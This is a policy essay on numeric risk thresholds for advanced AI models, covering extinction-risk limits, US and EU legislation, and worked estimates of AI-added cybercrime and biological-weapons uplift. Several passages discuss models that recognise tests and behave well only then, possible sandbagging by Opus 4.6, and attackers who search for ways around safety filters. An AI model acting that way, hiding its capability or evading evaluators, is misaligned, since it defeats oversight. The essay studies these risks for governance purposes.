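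In the experiments they recommend, some participants plan a fictitious attack with only the internet, while others also have the AI model. Experts then rate the plans. A model is an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any stage of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

- raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, for example from 5% to 30%
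- raises the accuracy or completeness of the plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- takes a non-expert at least halfway to an expert's performance, if that is a gain of at least 10 points

The 25 points match a "yellow line" that Anthropic had used in its tests. Raman and colleagues chose this level because it leaves a margin below Anthropic's "red line", at which a non-expert performs like an expert. The number therefore came from one of the AI companies it would constrain. The same figure is also used for two different purposes. A plan that is 25 points more accurate may still fail completely if the missing step is the difficult one.

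The increase in success probability can be turned into a rate of harm only with a further assumption:

**extra successful attacks per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success**

If there is one attempt every ten years, a rise of 25 percentage points in the chance of success means an average of one extra successful attack every 40 years. If there are ten attempts a year, it means an average of 2.5 extra successful attacks a year. The expected harm therefore differs by a factor of 100 between the two cases, under the same threshold.

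Raman and colleagues' other figure concerns deception, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in tests. Unless there is strong evidence that a model is safe, they would treat it as an intolerable risk once it identifies its situation correctly at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Distinguishing 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 150 test cases, far less testing than anything in aviation requires. But they acknowledge that a deceptive model could answer at random on purpose, and they have less confidence in this number than in the general rule against deceiving evaluators. Most of their remaining thresholds, for cyberattacks, persuasion or job losses, are qualitative.

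### Figures for human extinction

Most published figures for the risk of extinction from AI are estimates of its size. For example, the median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Few people have proposed a maximum acceptable risk, and their figures differ greatly.

The physicist Arthur Compton named one of the first numeric risk thresholds, for nuclear weapons. In a 1959 interview, he recalled deciding during the Second World War that the atomic bomb project should stop if the chance of the explosion destroying the Earth was more than about 3 in a million. There was no industry whose accident rate he could have used to set the figure. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later insisted that the physicists had shown that a chain reaction destroying the Earth was impossible, so the project may never have used the threshold in the way Compton remembered.

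Adrian Kent, another physicist, derived a much stricter limit in 2004, after fears that a new particle collider might create matter that would consume the planet. Defenders of the experiment had cited a bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of catastrophe. Kent pointed out that with six billion people alive, this still allowed 120 expected deaths. The risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 10 billion per year to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards. Counting future generations would make the limit even stricter.

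The economist Charles Jones reached a very different answer for AI in 2024 by weighing extinction against economic growth. In one version of the model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People do best to keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point a 1% chance of losing everything cancels out a 10% gain. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, and that multiple rises by 0.1 a year as people get richer, they stop after *T* years:

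6 + 0.1 × *T* = 10, so *T* = 40 years

By then the total chance of extinction is about a third. The result depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already well off. If it loses value somewhat faster, they stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%.

A risk of 1% a year to eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths a year, whereas Kent's limit allows fewer than one. Much of the gap arises because Kent used the risk that regulators let one activity impose on the public, while Jones used the risk that a typical person would accept in return for becoming far richer, and gave no weight to people who aren't born yet. Anyone who thinks that a few companies should not gamble with everyone else's lives will find Kent's standard more relevant, even if Jones's calculation is correct.

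### The proposals side by side

The table converts each figure to a yearly probability where that is possible.

| Proposal | Harm | Probability and exposure unit | Per year | Where the number came from, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Deaths, damage or another chosen harm | None proposed; 12 months suggested as the period | – | Reviewed nuclear, aviation, shipping and space limits, but want regulators to choose |
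| Campos and colleagues | A language model enables damage to critical infrastructure | 10% per year | 1 in 10 | Form from aviation and nuclear power; the number is an example |
| Caputo and colleagues | A serious harm | 1% acceptable, 5% not; no unit | Not convertible | Form from nuclear and aviation risk matrices; the numbers are examples |
| Raman and colleagues | A weapons attack succeeds | 25 points more per attempt | 1 in 40, if there is one attempt per decade | Anthropic's test line, to leave a margin below expert level |
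| Raman and colleagues | A model tells tests from real use | 60% of test cases | Not convertible | No other industry; set a little above guessing |
| Compton | Destruction of the Earth by an atomic bomb | 3 in a million for the project | Not convertible | No other industry; no derivation given |
| Kent | Extinction from a physics experiment | 1 in 10 billion per year | 1 in 10 billion | Radiation protection, for consistency with existing policy |
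| Jones | Extinction from AI | About 4% to 33% over the whole period of use | 1 in 100 | Economics, to balance the risk against growth |

Unlike the railway and heart valve limits, none of the AI figures was set by taking an accident rate and adding a margin. Kent's limit comes closest, but it was meant for a particle collider.

### Laws that set a severity but no probability

American legislators have been readier to define a catastrophe than to limit its probability. The California bill that became law in September 2025 covers incidents that contribute to about 50 or more deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Fitzgerald in *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. The enacted law also counts serious injuries. It refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident but sets no probability at which a risk becomes material.

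According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal proposal from June 2026 largely copied its definition of catastrophic risk from recent state measures. Roll Call (2026) reported that the proposal would require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model poses such a risk. Developers would therefore continue to choose their own thresholds.

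The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, uses nearly the same definition, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But it also defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Independent organisations licensed by the government would check whether the largest developers achieve this level.

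This test accounts for probability but sets no upper limit on risk. If a model brought $1 trillion in benefits a year and the assessor valued a life at $10 million, the benefits would outweigh any risk below 100,000 expected deaths a year. The test also doesn't distinguish between people who benefit from the model and people who only bear the risk, which was one of the objections to Starr's method. British regulators would rule out any risk to an individual above a fixed level, whatever the benefits.

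In October 2026, journalists reported on draft legislation that Anthropic had been discussing with lawmakers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) says the draft would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Wilkins's *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, adds that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or a model escaping the developer's control. It also says an independent monitor would have 72 hours to report the threat to the Commerce Department, which could take the evidence to a federal judge.

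Critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). A company spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The critics' complaint isn't quite right, because the figure of 50 deaths marks where the government's power to intervene begins, and doesn't mean that 49 deaths are acceptable. A more serious problem is that the proposal gives no probability. Britain's limit for major industrial sites also concerns accidents with 50 or more deaths, but it specifies a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. Under the American definitions, one judge could regard a 1 in 5,000 chance as material and another could dismiss it.

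A definition based on single incidents can also exclude a larger danger while including a smaller one. It would exclude a model that contributed to 100 separate incidents with 40 deaths each, or 4,000 deaths in total. But it might include a model with a 1% chance of causing one incident with 60 deaths, although the expected toll is less than one death.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out of a law that mainly requires companies to publish their plans. Such a law only has to identify the dangers a company must address, and a precise probability would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. That argument is weaker for the October draft, in which the same words would determine whether the government can stop a release.

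Some US senators have considered regulating AI without a risk threshold. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This is similar to the British duty to keep reducing risk, but without Britain's fixed limits.

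### What the EU asks companies to define

Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers of the most advanced models commit to specifying in advance their criteria for an acceptable "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from such models. They must then use those criteria to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. The code is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

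CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria normally take the form of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities, and fixed before a company assesses the model. The company may release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but the code doesn't specify its size.

Under the AI code, the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable. The main protection is that it can't change the threshold after seeing the results, which addresses one of the temptations that Koessler and colleagues describe. But the threshold can still be too loose from the start, and two companies can comply with very different ones. The EU's rules for driverless cars also let the manufacturer set the threshold, but they at least use human driving as a baseline, while the AI code has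 no equivalent baseline.

### Who may set the number

In most dangerous industries, the government sets a safety standard and companies have to prove that their products meet it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found this arrangement in nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation. The standards vary by country. For example, the US limit for serious damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French limit is ten times stricter. But every operator in a country works under the same rules, whereas AI companies mostly write their own.

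Khlaaf and West argue that the companies have used this freedom to loosen existing standards. In their account, AI developers and the research groups around them adopted terms such as "safety" and "safety case" from engineering but dropped the demanding methods behind them. Talk of an arms race with China and of speculative threats to humanity then made it seem reasonable to put poorly tested models into military and other critical systems. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a standard for such systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

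Their argument is convincing for AI that becomes part of an aircraft, a reactor or a weapon. Those systems already have thresholds, and a language model inside one shouldn't get a weaker limit because it is new. The argument is less convincing for a chatbot that might help someone plan an attack. No regulator had set a limit for that kind of harm, so the companies had none to loosen, though they may have set their own limit too loosely.

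Most researchers who propose numeric thresholds agree that companies shouldn't have the final say on them. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate choice, and Campos and colleagues want a democratic process. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. The researchers disagree mostly about what companies should do in the meantime. Campos and colleagues want companies to openly state their own risk tolerance, after consulting the public, and to justify any large departure from other industries' norms. They reason that every release already involves accepting some level of risk, and that outsiders can't criticise a level nobody has written down.

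Governments could take a long time to set a threshold. Behrens and Özcan note that risk limits often came only after a disaster. The United States, for example, passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho failed. If a company proposed a provisional number, legislators would at least have a specific figure to reject.

A provisional threshold can become permanent because people get used to it. Khlaaf and West's warning applies here even if the first threshold is set honestly, since a developer that profits from releasing models has little reason to tighten it later. Competition makes this worse. Caputo and colleagues point out that society bears the combined risk from all the companies, but each company sets a limit only for its own models. If five companies each accepted a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, the public would face a chance of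 nearly 5%, which none of the companies had chosen or had to defend. Only someone with authority over all of them could limit the total risk and divide that limit among them.

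## Applying the procedure to an advanced AI model

Cybercrime is probably the easiest case for the procedure. Criminals were stealing through computers long before language models could help them, so there is a historical record to use, and much of the harm is financial loss that has already been measured. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) uses that record to derive a limit on who may use a model. It follows the method of Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, who first estimate the harm attackers do without AI and then how much a model with given test scores would add.

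### Harm and exposure unit

Both groups count harm in dollars per year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) chose dollars for simplicity in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, although they point out that an attack on critical infrastructure can also kill people.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses $1 billion a year as its reference level. The figure comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, where it refers to the damage from a single incident. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch, but it has large effects. In their calculation, the biggest source of added harm is phishing, at $10,000 per successful attack. None of these attacks would count under California's definition, but together they can reach the yearly limit without any catastrophe. A regulator who worries about disasters therefore needs a different limit from one who worries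 about fraud.

A yearly limit also gets harder to meet as more people use a model. A limit per conversation would avoid this, but total harm could then grow with the number of users.

### Reference class and base rate

The reference class is cybercrime from before AI gave attackers much help. For the base rate, the July paper uses an estimate of $500 billion a year by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, and also looked at global spending on security. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Many victims never report a loss, so the larger figure is the better base rate, even with a tenfold range.

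Murray and colleagues work from the bottom up. One of their nine models covers gangs that attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays:

**10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year**

The 6.4% is the product of nine probabilities, one for each step of the attack. For example, the gang has a 60% chance of getting in and a 65% chance of spreading to other machines. Real data allow a rough check of the result. If everyone in the business earned as much per person as these gangs, ransom payments worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024.

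Base rates for cybercrime go out of date faster than those for heart valves, which stay useful for a decade, because criminals respond to their victims, while hearts don't respond to the valve. In one survey, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. The gang Cl0p used to encrypt files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may be out of date. The baseline also can't be renewed once most criminals use AI, because nobody will be able to measure how much cybercrime there would be without it.

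### From test scores to added harm

Crime statistics rarely show which attacks succeeded because of AI, so researchers have asked experts for estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one step of an attack on a large company, creating and installing malicious software. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, because it records how long the fastest human team took on each. For each of five puzzles, which had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours, the experts estimated a gang's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve.

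The researchers told the experts to assume a 25% chance without AI. The experts estimated the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of that time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole set. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

The nine cybercrime models extend this to whole attacks. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for the small-business ransomware model, which took 50 estimates each per round. To cover the other eight, the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model, with the following results:

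| Small-business ransomware | Most likely yearly harm | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AI of autumn 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every task in both test sets | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $102 million baseline can't be meaningfully compared with the figures in the table, because it comes from multiplying single best guesses, while they come from a simulation that combines wide ranges. The small difference between them therefore doesn't show that the AI of 2025 added almost no risk. When Murray and colleagues compare averages instead, AI raises the risk in seven of the nine models. For ransomware, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

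In the other two models, AI seemed to make attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average on its own, so the drop may be partly an artefact of those ranges. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The July paper starts from the global total. It divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and calculates for each:

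**added harm = extra attempts × their success rate × damage per success**

The phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI. AI adds a fifth, or 16 million attempts. Of these, 12% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion. The table groups the ten kinds into six.

| Kind of attack | Harm without AI ($ billion) | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm ($ billion) |
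|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 | 20% | 12% | 19.2 |
| Simple malicious software | 40 | 15% | 12% | 7.2 |
| Email fraud against businesses | 85 | 15% | 20% | 15.0 |
| Ransomware, smaller businesses | 55 | 10% | 30% | 8.3 |
| Ransomware and data theft, large companies | 150 | 10% | 60% | 18.0 |
| Well-defended targets and infrastructure | 90 | 2–5% | 1% or less | 0.2 |
| Total | 500 | | | 67.9 |

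Only the 60% figure comes from testing an AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers chose the other inputs themselves and adjusted the baseline figures to add up to $500 billion.

The test result therefore has little influence on the total. With a score of zero, the added harm would still be $49.9 billion, about fifty times the reference level, because most of it comes from simple crimes that the test doesn't measure. The formula includes no benefit from AI for criminals who are already active. If their attacks in the first five rows succeeded at the same rates as the extra attacks, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The formula also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If that help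 cancelled all the harm in the first four rows, $18 billion would remain.

### Margin

A limit of $1 billion is 0.2% of the baseline, so the margin is 0.002. Regulators of older technologies have set both lower and higher margins. The US nuclear safety goals allow 0.1% of everyday risk, and the German railway rule allows 5% of a child's everyday risk. The July paper's margin wasn't based on these rules, but the comparison helps show how much the limit depends on the margin. The next table gives the added harm for a model like Mythos Preview under different kinds of access.

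| Who can use the model | Added harm ($ billion a year) | If the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model's files published | 135.8 | 27.2 to 271.6 | 27% |
| The general public, through the developer | 67.9 | 13.6 to 135.8 | 14% |
| The public, with stronger safety filters | 39.3 | 7.9 to 78.7 | 8% |
| Vetted customers only | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.63 | 0.06% |
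| The developer's own staff | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | almost 0% |

The same two kinds of access pass whether the margin is 0.1%, 0.2% or 5%. Stating the limit as a share of the baseline would remove the effect of the tenfold uncertainty about the size of cybercrime, because the added harm rises and falls with the baseline.

The differences between the rows are much less well supported, because they depend on how far each kind of access keeps criminals out, and the researchers say they guessed these values without a source. Their firmer result is that, to stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public model (0.7% to 7% across the range of baselines).

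### Apportionment

Suppose the $1 billion covers all AI models, and five companies each have one as capable as Mythos Preview. If the companies split the total equally, each would get $200 million. Even giving access only to vetted customers, at $320 million, would exceed that share.

This division assumes that the harms add up, as failures of an aircraft's landing gear and autopilot do. AI models are closer to substitutes, because a criminal who already has one good model gains little from a second. If four companies stay within their shares and the fifth publishes its model's files, the added harm is still roughly $136 billion, and the other four companies' caution has prevented almost none of it. Each of the four could truthfully argue that dropping its own safeguards would make little difference. Anthropic calls this "a collective action problem" in its safety policy.

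*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore proposes a common minimum instead of shares. Any model that can complete the whole simulated network attack would need stronger safeguards, whichever company made it. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" risk under its own framework and introduced safeguards and a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but the company had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

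Another difficulty is that copies of a single model share the same weaknesses, so they can all fail together, in what aviation would call a failure with a shared cause. A safeguard that limits criminals to 1.5% of public access could stop nearly all of them all year, or it could stop every one of them for 360 days and then fail completely for about five, after somebody publishes a way around it. The expected harm is about $1 billion either way, but in the second case it all occurs within a week.

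### Demonstration

The proposed trigger is at least easy to test. It applies when the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's completion rate is above zero. With the type of interval the July paper uses, a single success is enough. Ten failures in ten attempts are harder to interpret, since the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

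The result also depends on how much computing the testers pay for. When they let models read and write ten times as much text during an attack, performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The trigger therefore has to specify a computing budget, which an attacker with more money can exceed.

Testing a safeguard against random requests takes comparatively few trials. If the target is that no more than 1.5% of harmful requests get through, the rule of three requires only 200 randomly chosen requests without a failure. But attackers don't choose at random. Someone who tries 100 independent ways around a filter that stops 98.5% of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then share it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the tests that developers use, identifies a similar mistake in many of them, which is to treat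 the frequency of failures on a test as the probability of failure.

Evidence about AI models also goes out of date within months. When Murray and colleagues ran their cybercrime models in autumn 2025, the best AI model had solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the figure was about 93%, too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart. By contrast, a trial of a diabetes drug can run for years because the drug stays the same. Part of the solution is to fix the link between scores and probabilities in advance, as Murray and colleagues do. Each new AI model then only has to be tested, though this stops working once models pass everything in the test set.

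For AI that speeds up AI research, the July paper uses the pace of change itself as the threshold, because nobody can yet model the harm. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. The researchers derived this by comparing two existing thresholds. OpenAI's was five times the normal pace for several months, and Anthropic's was double the normal pace for a year. If "several" means three, both amount to one extra year of progress:

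**(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months**

On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before the release of Mythos Preview. That is 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so the threshold was not crossed. The trend has to come from a fixed period. If it kept being updated, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too and might never cross the threshold.

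### Why biological harm got no number

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same formula to biological weapons but does not calculate a figure. For cybercrime, there are records of attempts, successes and damage, so later data can correct a bad estimate. But there have been effectively no successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so experts would have to estimate the yearly number of attempts, the chance of success and the death toll without a record of attacks to check their estimates against.

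Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. The researchers divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, and models do very well on them. Leading models score about 52% on one test of practical virology problems, compared with about 22% for human experts. There are no generally accepted tests for the stages that depend on materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

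Anthropic's trials, which compare plans that people write with and without the model, come closest to covering a whole attack. Claude Opus 4 improved the plans' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could. An earlier RAND experiment found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without AI, but it used models from 2024 or earlier.

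Better knowledge can add significant risk even while the practical stages remain difficult, so the July paper's suggestion that it may add little is only partly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through the knowledge stages and a 1% chance of getting through the practical ones, or 1 in 1,000 overall. If AI raises the first chance to 50%, the total becomes 1 in 200. The practical stages still keep the probability low, but a fivefold rise matters for an attack that could kill millions. The researchers also warn that laboratory automation is making the practical stages easier.

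They conclude that a limit would first need separate expert estimates for each stage. It could then apply when AI raised the overall chance of success by a set factor, such as two, mainly through the practical stages. It seems right not to give a number until those estimates exist. Drug regulators did something similar when they excluded the cohort of concern from their general limit for impurities, but they could usually use animal data for a related chemical instead.

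### A catastrophe that has never happened

The absence of past attacks is still some evidence, and Murray and colleagues say that for biological weapons it sets an upper bound on the risk. Such a bound can be weak, however. Suppose that advanced AI models have been in use for a total of 200 model-years (one model-year is one model used for one year) without causing a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the rate is probably below 3 in 200, or 1.5% per model-year. With 50 such models in use, this allows an average of up to 0.75 catastrophes a year, which means up to a 53% chance of at least one in a year.

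To show a rate below 1 in a million per model-year, the same 50 models would have to run for 60,000 years without a catastrophe. Even the weak bound assumes that the models stay equally dangerous, so a clean record from models that couldn't carry out a network attack is poor evidence about the risk from models that can.

### Whether older industries are the right comparison

Some researchers think the difficulty goes beyond missing data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, objects that the classical methods assume engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. It traces these methods to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a severe accident down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. A general-purpose AI model works in settings that nobody specified, and its errors can look like correct answers. The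 British aviation regulators' count of 100 catastrophic conditions was rough, but it covered the failures of a machine they understood.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is such a guarantee. AI developers can't yet offer one, because they train their models instead of designing them part by part and have little ability to explain why a model behaves as it does. This is a serious objection to borrowing aviation's number without its guarantee.

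Those who favour explicit risk models reply that the alternative is to make the same judgements without writing them down. Murray and colleagues point out that a company's prediction of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significant" harm. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a cybercrime model, and the expert who reviewed it objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, who was judging attacks without AI. Nobody knows AI's added effect well enough to run the same test on estimates of it.

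The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Murray and Papadatos helped write both the workshop paper and the work it criticises, and the workshop paper calls for improving risk models rather than abandoning them. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand.

Statistical testing can also support a more modest claim. A regulator could treat AI safeguards as the British nuclear guideline treats safety software, and assume that any filter fails at least once in 100 attempts, a rate that testers can check with 300 trials. Measures outside the model, such as fraud checks at banks, would have to provide the rest of the protection. Attackers who search for weaknesses would still succeed more often than random trials do, so the regulator would have to assume a failure rate higher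 than the trials indicate.

### Thresholds stated in words

A threshold stated in words is no easier to check. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that Anthropic, in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold. As a precaution, the company treats Opus 4.7 as having crossed it. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" level for biological and chemical threats.

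A model crosses Anthropic's upper threshold if it gives expert-backed teams significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7 and many existing models already meet this description if it is read literally, but said that a literal reading did not match the risks its policy was about. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold and expected to revise the wording.

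Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but an outsider can't check that judgement against the published wording. A numeric limit would be harder to reinterpret after the results are known, though for biological weapons the company would still lack the evidence to show it had met the limit.
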